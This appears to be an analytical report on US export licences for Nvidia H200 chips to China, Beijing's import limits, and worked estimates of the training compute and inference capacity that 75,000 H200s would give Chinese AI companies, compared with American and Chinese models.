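Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne and The Express Tribune. Chinese chipmakers need large, steady orders to improve their products and pay for new factories. If Alibaba and ByteDance could buy all the H200s they wanted, they would have less reason to buy slower chips with less mature software from Huawei and others.

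Preferring Chinese chips for inference makes sense as a compromise between these aims. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match, and AsiaOne describes it as especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. Inference is easier to move to other chips because engineers can adapt a finished model to new hardware without retraining it. Demand for inference also grows with the number of users, so Beijing could give domestic chipmakers a large market by reserving this work for Chinese chips, without holding back the companies' best models too much.

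The condition would be hard to police, since a company can switch an H200 between the two jobs at any time. A limit on the number of imported chips is easier to enforce. A company with only 10,000 H200s would probably want to save them for training anyway.

The other worry was security, as it had been with the H20. The terms of the H200 sales are unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials, since every batch had to pass through an American laboratory and exporters had to give BIS lists of certain remote users. Dependence on American chips was also a security risk because the supply could end quickly, as it had when Washington stopped H20 sales with little warning in April 2025 and did again with Nvidia's own halt in November 2026.

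Beijing's limits made H200s more expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is also at least four times Nvidia's planned price for a module of eight. The limits don't explain the whole difference, because a complete server includes more than the module and Hopper chips had become more expensive to rent around the world. Still, these prices are good evidence that the companies wanted more H200s than they could get.

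Small quantities of chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to Reuters' sources, so China has somewhat more H200s than were delivered under license.

### Why not run the chips in Hong Kong?

Hong Kong has its own customs system, so chips can wait there without permission to enter the mainland. Reuters' sources did not explain why Chinese companies had not installed the chips in Hong Kong and used them over the internet, but there are several likely obstacles.

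One obstacle is space and power. Bloomberg estimates that 75,000 H200s fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, so 600,000 would need eight such centres in a city where land is scarce and expensive. Companies would also need servers, cooling and fast networks before the chips could work together. The whole stock therefore could not start running quickly, though part of it might.

The licences may be a bigger obstacle, because BIS approves each buyer based on that buyer's security arrangements. A company that planned to use its chips in a mainland data centre might need new permission to install them in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns the chips, Chinese companies have no right to use them.

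Beijing could also object, because running hundreds of thousands of H200s just across the border would defeat the purpose of keeping them out. Its officials gave their instructions directly to the companies, which do most of their business on the mainland and have good reason to stay on good terms with the government.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre chip sales to China, but its August forecast also left them out, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. The new information in November was that shipments had stopped. Kress did not give a date, so they may have stopped before she took over.

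Beijing's import limits may explain why Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, since there was little point in sending more if 600,000 really were waiting in Hong Kong. But Caixin links the change to Nvidia's new management, which it describes as clearly more cautious about China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia said its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the licence records.

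The Chinese sales also mattered little to Nvidia. They made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter, and were less profitable than the rest. Nvidia had also promised under the January rule not to delay American customers' orders, which was awkward because it expects to be short of supply until at least early 2028.

### Which limit mattered in practice?

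Five months after Trump's announcement, none of the licensed chips had shipped. Washington's approval process held up deliveries at first, but Beijing was also partly responsible, because the conditions on its own January approvals had discouraged companies from placing orders.

From July to October, Beijing's import limits were the main constraint. The big companies had American licences for 75,000 Nvidia chips each, had plenty of money and were eager to buy, but most of the chips did not arrive. Since November at the latest, Nvidia's halt alone has been enough to stop new deliveries. If Nvidia started shipping again, Beijing's limits would still restrict imports.

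The 75,000-chip cap has therefore not yet limited any company whose deliveries are known. It would limit Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent only if Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing let in several times as many chips as it has so far.

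## How large a model could 75,000 H200s train?

In 90 days, 75,000 H200s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. That is roughly half the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 and a quarter of the figure reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but more than twice what Anthropic needed for most of the models it released in 2026. A company that bought its full allowance and used every chip for a single three-month training run could therefore match the training compute of many leading American models.

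Few companies would do that, because AI labs spend most of their research compute on experiments. If a Chinese company divided its chips as other labs do, 75,000 H200s would leave it between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for finished models.

### The calculation

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds:

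training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

For 75,000 H200s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), this gives:

75,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table repeats this calculation for the number of H200s that several companies reportedly received, for the two licences that ByteDance and Tencent each hold, and for Alibaba's request. Each of the last three columns changes one assumption. All results are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

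| Chips | 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 30% utilisation | 8-bit | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 75,000 H200s | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 5.4 | 4.0 | 11 | 16 |
| 950,000 H200s | 29 | 22 | 58 | 88 |

The third row is more than double the second because the MI325X is faster than the H200. With a full allowance of MI325Xs alone, a company could do 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

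A single training run probably couldn't reach the combined figure of 5.4, though. Chips in a run work in step, so the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones, and AMD's chips need different software from Nvidia's. ByteDance would more likely train its main model on the H200s and use the AMD chips to run experiments or serve users.

### What size of model is that?

Training takes about six FLOP for each weight that processes a token, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Total compute is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

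Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula counts only the weights used for a given token, called active weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

A developer can use the same compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, makes an informed guess that the best ratio is about 60 tokens per active weight for a model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*). At that ratio, 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 800 billion active weights (6.4 trillion in total) on 48 trillion tokens.

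That is more than twenty times as many active weights as DeepSeek-V3. The amount of text is less unusual, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Developers often choose a smaller model and more text than the ideal ratio implies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This has limits, since a company would need about a thousand trillion tokens to spend the whole 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with DeepSeek-V3's active weights.

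### Is 40% utilisation realistic?

Published training reports support 35–40% utilization, though they come from smaller clusters. Meta reported in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 chips, presumably H100s, at 390 trillion FLOP/s each. That is 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is the same for the H100 and H200.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 gives enough detail to work out the utilisation. Training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.66 million chip-hours. This comes to about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia made for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

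In 2024, Meta reported using 38–43% of its chips' peak computing throughput when training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. ByteDance had reported 55% on 12,288 chips earlier that year, but those chips were older and slower, which made them easier to keep supplied with data.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% for Chinese companies' H800s, a lower range than usual because of the H800's weaker memory and connections. The H200 has neither weakness, so the range is probably too low for it.

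#### The 8-bit figures are too optimistic

The table's 8-bit column doubles the 16-bit one because the chips' peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic. But Meta and DeepSeek were already using 8-bit arithmetic for much of their work when they reached 390 and 343 trillion FLOP/s, only 20% and 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Both models use mixture of experts, which is hard to run efficiently, so 8-bit arithmetic may have done little more than offset the lost efficiency. At the speeds Meta and DeepSeek achieved, 75,000 H200s would do 2.0–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The 16-bit estimate is therefore reasonable for 8-bit training too, unless Chinese companies have since become much better at it.

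#### What slows down a large cluster

Each chip has to share its results with others many times a minute and often has to wait for theirs. Engineers can avoid some of this waiting by having chips calculate while data is moving, but that becomes harder as the cluster grows. It would be harder still if a company spread its 75,000 chips over several sites, because connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one.

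Broken chips also slow training. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 75,000 would stop every 40 minutes. After each failure, software has to replace the faulty part, load the latest saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that copy was saved. Meta still kept its cluster training more than 90% of the time, but its figure of 38–43% excludes the interruptions, which would lower it by a few percentage points.

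In mixture-of-experts models, some experts receive more tokens than others, so the chips holding the less-used experts sit idle until the others finish. Tokens also have to move between chips to reach their experts, which puts more load on the network.

Reinforcement learning has the lowest utilisation. In this stage, after training on text, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the real figure.

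This makes the table's 30% column a sensible estimate for a complete run. If a company trained on text for 60 days at 40% utilization and then did 30 days of reinforcement learning at 10%, its average would be 30%, and 75,000 chips would do 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How long could the run last?

A company can make up for a shortage of chips by training longer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the compute used in AI, estimates that the training time of leading models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Chips and methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can overtake one that is still running an older training job.

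In nine months, 75,000 H200s could do 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training took. The argument against such long runs is a little weaker for a Chinese company under the cap, because it has less reason to wait for better chips if the US government won't let it buy them. It would still miss out on better methods developed during the run.

### How does this compare with American models?

American developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that the companies know these numbers and could release them right away.

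The largest reported training run, for GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. At 40% utilisation, 75,000 H200s would need almost 13 months to match it, which is too long to be practical. ByteDance's or Tencent's full 150,000 chips would need five and a half months if they could all work on the same run.

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4 (July 2025) as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is twice as high, so Grok 4's is probably no longer the largest. A company with 75,000 H200s could repeat the Grok 4 run in six and a half months.

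Anthropic has since given a much lower figure for its own models. In early December 2026, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train them. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. According to backslashN, these figures include training after the text stage, such as reinforcement learning.

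A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 39 days on 75,000 H200s and a little under ten months on 10,000. These estimates are the strongest evidence that the cap would leave a company enough chips to train a very good model.

There are two reasons for caution. First, McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more compute. Second, Nesov supposes a training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5, which would take 75,000 H200s almost four months. He also guesses that the larger model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 19 months on the same chips.

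Some of the smaller Claude models may also have been trained on the outputs of larger ones, a method known as distillation. Nesov thinks this is possible for Claude Opus 4.8. The smaller model's compute total would not include the compute used to train the larger one, but a company starting from scratch would need the compute to train both, unless it could distill somebody else's model.

More compute also does not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to competition, which left OpenAI too little time to scale up the later stages of training on a larger model.

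### How does it compare with Chinese models?

The cap would allow a far larger training run than any used for the Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 that have good public estimates of training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 each took between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, based on the active parameter and token counts their developers reported. With 75,000 H200s, a company could complete any of these runs in two days or less.

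ByteDance's Doubao-pro was considerably larger, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI list that ends in mid-2025. ByteDance reportedly had 10,000 H200s by August 2026, enough to use more compute than that in a 90-day run.

The table lists both the American and Chinese training runs. The last column shows how long 75,000 H200s would take to complete each one at 40% utilisation. Only the first two rows describe models from 2026.

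| Model | Released | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Time on 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10 | press report | almost 13 months |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 2026 | under 1 | company statement | under 39 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 | Epoch AI estimate | 6.5 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 | hardware, training time and company statements | 6 months |
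| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 | speculative, probably 0.5–2 | 59 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 0.64 | benchmark scores | 25 days |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 2024 | 0.36 | benchmark scores | 14 days |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2024 | 0.25 | weights and tokens | 10 days |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.048 | weights and tokens | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 0.033 | weights and tokens | 31 hours |
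| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 0.030 | weights and tokens | 28 hours |

The estimates from benchmark scores are the least reliable. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its real compute and an earlier Qwen model at almost twice, perhaps because their developers used compute unusually efficiently. The estimate for GLM-4-Plus could be too high for the same reason.

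The Chinese companies have surely trained larger models since, so the gap between the cap and their current runs is smaller than the table suggests. Money also used to limit some of them. At the $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 90 days on 75,000 chips would cost about $240–490 million. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent $141 million on all its research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. A cap of 75,000 would have made no difference to either company at the time, but Alibaba and ByteDance have far larger budgets.

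### How much compute is left for the final run?

Before the final training run, researchers test new methods on smaller models and train others that they never release. They also use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for the new model to learn from. Writing a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, but chips run at much lower utilisation when writing, so generating large amounts of synthetic data can still occupy many chips.

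Labs do all this because mistakes in a large training run are expensive. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit to one.

Denain and Wu provide the best estimate of the split. They compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, although that figure is a lower bound.

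OpenAI still seems to divide its compute in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half its compute that year for R&D. Half of those chips, at 40% utilisation, would take about 34 days to train GPT-6 Astra, or 9% of a year's R&D compute. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, so the real share may well be lower.

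The table below shows the totals these shares give for a year of computing on the capped chips, again in units of 10²⁶ FLOP and at 40% utilisation. The last column assumes that half the chips serve users.

| Chips | All for R&D, MiniMax's share | All for R&D, OpenAI's share | Half for R&D, OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 75,000 H200s | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
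| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 950,000 H200s | 27 | 11 | 5.7 |

Each total covers the final training runs for all the models a company finishes in a year. A company that had 75,000 H200s and divided its compute as OpenAI does could train one model a year near the upper limit that McCandlish gave for most Claude models, or several smaller ones. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take about eleven years of its budget for final runs.

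The last column is probably too pessimistic for Chinese companies, since Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips for inference. American labs also use more than half of their compute for R&D in some years. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

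Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, by reading published research, hiring people from other laboratories or training on the output of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share does not fit, since it is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI doubts that copying saves much, because both Chinese companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs.

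A company can also run its experiments on other chips and save the H200s for the final run. Many experiments are small enough for older Nvidia chips or Chinese ones, although engineers then have to make sure the results carry over to the H200. Saving the H200s would matter most to a company with only 10,000 of them. If it used them for everything and followed OpenAI's split, its final runs for the year would add up to about half the compute of Doubao-pro, a model from 2024. If it kept them for final runs all year, it could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most 2026 Claude models needed.

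## How many users could 75,000 H200s serve?

Running a model the size of DeepSeek R1, 75,000 H200s could process roughly 6 to 32 trillion tokens a day at ordinary response speeds. That might be enough for 250 million or more people who chat with an AI a few times a day, but only 10–50 million who use an office assistant heavily. ByteDance's Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, so the capped chips could have processed perhaps 4–18% of those tokens.

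These figures show only what the chips could do, since Beijing reportedly wants companies to keep their H200s for training.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's prompt. All its tokens are available at once, so the chips can fetch a weight from memory and use it for thousands of tokens. They spend most of their time calculating, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can process the prompt.

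In the second phase, called decoding, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to generate tokens one at a time and read the model's weights from memory for each one. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits the speed of decoding.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, shows how different the memory and arithmetic limits are. Its 37 billion active weights take up 37 GB at 8 bits each. A server with eight H200s can read 38.4 TB of memory per second, so it could write at most about 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. The server's peak arithmetic speed would be enough for over 200,000 tokens per second.

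Companies avoid wasting that arithmetic capacity by serving many users together, since the chips can fetch a weight once and use it for everyone. In a small test of eight H20s running DeepSeek-V3.1, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025) recorded 38 tokens per second with one user and 865 in total with 64. Each of the 64 users got about 14 tokens per second, so sharing made the service slower for each user but far cheaper to run.

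Users can share fewer weight reads in mixture-of-experts models because their tokens need different experts. With many users, the chips may have to read nearly all of the DeepSeek model's 671 billion weights at each step, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). Eight H200s need about 17 milliseconds for that, which limits each user to 57 tokens per second.

### Why the H200's memory matters so much

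The chips also have to store a KV cache for each user. It holds intermediate results for all the text so far, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. DeepSeek R1's cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, or 0.56 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory. The model's weights take 671 GB, which leaves room for about 800 such conversations. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little for the weights, so a company has to split the model between at least two servers. The connections between servers are much slower than those inside one.

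The effect is large. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark in which each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. When every user gets 50 tokens per second, each H200 processes 982 tokens per second, counting input and output, according to *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*. Each H100 processes 74, according to *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, though the two chips have the same peak speed. The H200's lead shrinks from thirteenfold to about twofold if users can wait longer. Some of the lead may also come from software, since SemiAnalysis tried more programs on the H200.

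The H20 has only 15% of the H200's peak speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. It therefore takes almost seven times as long to read a long prompt, but is nearly as fast at writing for a few users at once.

The H20's smaller memory becomes a problem when there are many users. Eight H20s have 97 GB left after loading DeepSeek R1, enough for about 170 of the 8,000-token conversations. Bandwidth would limit a full server to around 7,000 output tokens per second, compared with 28,000 for eight H200s. A company with many H20s could narrow this gap by spreading one copy of the model over several servers, which leaves more memory for users. The H200 therefore generates output somewhere between 1.2 and 4 times as fast as the H20, well short of its almost sevenfold advantage in peak speed.

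### How many tokens a day?

DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its servers, each with eight H800s, generated an average of 14,800 tokens per second. A company with 75,000 H200s could fill 9,375 eight-chip servers, which would generate about 12 trillion tokens a day at that rate.

This is too high, because DeepSeek used separate servers for reading prompts and generating responses. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that the 14,800 figure applies only to generating responses, or decoding. The servers that read prompts each processed 73,700 tokens per second.

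These speeds are consistent with DeepSeek's daily totals. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's report, gives 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, on an average of 226.75 servers. At the reported speeds, reading that much input would take about 95 servers and writing the output another 131, for a total of about 227, almost exactly the number DeepSeek used.

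So the figures are consistent, but the servers averaged only about 8,600 output tokens per second each. At that rate, 75,000 chips would generate 6.9 trillion tokens a day and process 25 trillion input tokens, for a total of 32 trillion.

More than half of DeepSeek's input was text that its system had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The servers could load the stored results from disk, which takes far less work than calculating them again. Excluding these cached tokens, the total for 75,000 chips falls to 18 trillion tokens a day.

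H200s should do better than this because their memory is larger and faster than the H800's, which is the same as the H100's. Better software can also raise throughput. A few months after DeepSeek's report, the inference program SGLang reached 22,300 output tokens per second per server of eight H100s with 2,000-token prompts, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

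But DeepSeek's service was slow, giving users 20–22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. That is faster than most people read, but tiresome if the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first. DeepSeek also switched some servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service. A company that left its spare chips idle at night instead would process about 26 trillion tokens a day, including cached ones.

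### How speed, length and model size change the answer

SemiAnalysis' H200 tests up to May 2026 show how much response speed affects the number of users the chips can serve. The table applies the results to 75,000 chips, again for DeepSeek R1 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and with nothing cached.

| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens a day on 75,000 H200s | Output only |
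|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | 9.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 50 | 982 | 6.4 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| 75 | 647 | 4.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 100 | 249 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| Highest total measured | 2,965 | 19 trillion | 2.1 trillion |

Raising each user's speed from 30 to 100 tokens per second cuts the total by more than 80%, because fewer users can share each pass through the weights. The same happens on other hardware. In one setup described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, generating answers ten times as fast reduced output per chip about thirtyfold.

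The table's benchmark figure is less certain than it looks. On another page, SemiAnalysis lists the H200 at 1,302 tokens per second per chip at a user speed of 57, a third more than the table's figure at 50. Using the higher figure would raise the daily total to 8.4 trillion tokens.

Long conversations reduce capacity because their caches fill the memory. At 100,000 tokens, a DeepSeek R1 conversation needs about 7 GB, so a server of eight H200s has room for only 65 of them. Even with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, the cloud company FPT got at most 918 tokens per second on 100,000-token prompts.

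The newest Chinese models are also much larger than DeepSeek R1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, more than eight H200s can hold in memory. SemiAnalysis says in *InferenceX* that Hopper chips struggle "to serve K3 at all". By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has only 6 billion active weights, a sixth as many as DeepSeek R1, so the same chips could process several times as many tokens. Any estimate for a real company therefore depends on which of its models people use.

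### How much of Doubao's traffic could the chips carry?

ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, announced in June 2026 that its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. That was over ten times as many as a year earlier, according to the Securities Times article *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

The announcement gives only one total for "usage", which normally means input plus output tokens. The total probably includes cached input, since ByteDance charges for that too. Its new Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, or 1.2 yuan if they are cached, and 30 yuan per million output tokens.

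If Doubao's traffic had the same mix as DeepSeek's, the 180 trillion tokens would be about 79 trillion cached, 62 trillion new input and 39 trillion output. The 75,000 chips could then serve 18% of that traffic at DeepSeek's efficiency. If the 180 trillion excluded cached tokens, the chips could serve 10%.

This 18% is the high estimate in the table. The low estimate uses the SemiAnalysis result at 50 tokens per second and assumes no input is cached. For the two licences, both estimates assume that an MI325X performs 25% better than an H200, in line with its memory bandwidth, and that AMD's software works as well as Nvidia's.

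| Chips | Low: tokens a day | Share of Doubao | High: tokens a day | Share of Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | 0.8 trillion | 0.5% | 4.3 trillion | 2.4% |
| 75,000 H200s | 6.4 trillion | 3.5% | 32 trillion | 18% |
| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 14 trillion | 8% | 72 trillion | 40% |
| 950,000 H200s | 81 trillion | 45% | 406 trillion | 226% |

Video makes the comparison harder because ByteDance leads China's video generation market, and a video token takes a different amount of compute from a text token. In *Alibaba Cloud lifts MaaS revenue with deeper focus on AI coding*, Cheng reports an Alibaba Cloud executive's complaint that many people confuse growth in video tokens with growth in text tokens. The complaint is fair, although the executive had an interest in making it because Alibaba is stronger in text.

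The shares are also out of date, and probably too high for December. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reported in June that Doubao had passed 180 trillion tokens a day, up from 120 trillion by early April, according to a headline carried with the announcement. If Doubao kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 400 trillion by early December, and 75,000 H200s could carry only 2–8% of it. In mid-2025, they could have handled all of Doubao's traffic at DeepSeek's efficiency.

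The national totals call for more caution. Fortune (2026) reported that China's National Data Administration put the whole country's usage at 140 trillion tokens a day in March. Doubao alone would account for most of that. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports a national figure of over 500 trillion in June. Usage may have grown that fast, or the two figures may count different things. A company's 75,000 H200s could have processed 1–6% of the June total.

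#### Alibaba's traffic

Alibaba has disclosed less. Its Qwen 3.6-Plus model processed a record 1.4 trillion tokens in one day in April, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026). Even on the low estimate, 75,000 H200s could handle more than four times that. But that total covers only one model, and token use on Alibaba's model platform had recently grown sixfold in three months, according to MarketBeat.

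Alibaba's revenue gives a rough idea of how many tokens it processes. In August, its annualized sales of model services were over 16 billion yuan, or about 44 million yuan a day, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. If customers paid an average of 1.2–6 yuan per million tokens, the range of Doubao 2.1 Pro's input prices, Alibaba was selling 7–37 trillion tokens a day, about as many as 75,000 H200s could process. This estimate leaves out people who use Alibaba's apps for free, and it would be too low if customers mostly bought cheaper models.

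### How many people is that?

Someone who asks an AI ten questions a day, each taking 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, uses 25,000 tokens a day. The capped chips could serve about 250 million such people at 6.4 trillion tokens a day, or 1.3 billion at 32 trillion. The Doubao app had over 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), so 75,000 H200s might be enough for all of them if they used it only for chat.

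Doubao's real traffic works out to about 900,000 tokens a day per app user. Hardly anyone chats that much, so most of the tokens must come from other sources, including business customers, video and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps).

An Alibaba promotion in November gives a better idea of how many tokens a working user needs. Yicai Global's *Top Chinese Livestreamer Sells Two Trillion Tokens for Alibaba* reports that Li Jiaqi sold 100,000 monthly cards for Alibaba's office assistant, QwenWork. The cards came with about two trillion tokens in total, or 20 million each. A customer who used the whole allowance would need about 670,000 tokens a day, so the capped chips could serve between 10 million and 48 million such customers. Many people who bought a card for one cent will surely use much less.

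### What agents and long reasoning do to demand

A coding task can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to Cheng. An agent looks up information, runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. At every step, its model needs the whole history of the task again.

An agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and add 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. Its input over the whole task would total almost 7 million tokens, but only about 119,000 of them would be new. The service can load the other 98% from its cache. SemiAnalysis likewise reports that over 95% of the input was cached in the coding sessions it uses for its agent benchmark.

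Agents therefore increase token counts much faster than they increase the arithmetic. If agents produce much of Doubao's traffic, 75,000 H200s could handle more than 18% of it. But the caches take up memory, and agents often need large ones because their histories are very long. A service that runs out of memory must fetch caches from slower storage or recalculate them.

Reasoning, by contrast, takes a lot of compute because it adds output. Models like DeepSeek R1 write out their working before they answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it writes 21 times as much as it would without reasoning. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 75,000 chips could write about 14 billion 500-token answers a day without reasoning, but only 660 million with that much reasoning. At DeepSeek's speed, each of those reasoned answers would also take eight minutes. People don't want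 to wait that long, so companies may have to run the chips in a faster but less efficient way.

### How do H200s compare with Nvidia's newer systems?

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, linked by connections fast enough for the chips to work almost like one large server. SemiAnalysis compared it with the H200 on DeepSeek R1, using the same prompt lengths, answer lengths and 8-bit arithmetic for both.

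| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | GB300, tokens/s per chip | H200, tokens/s per chip | GB300 advantage per chip | GB300 advantage per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 8,552 | 1,302 | 6.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 94 | 5,667 | 779 | 7.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 130 | 3,404 | 611 | 5.6 times | 3.6 times |

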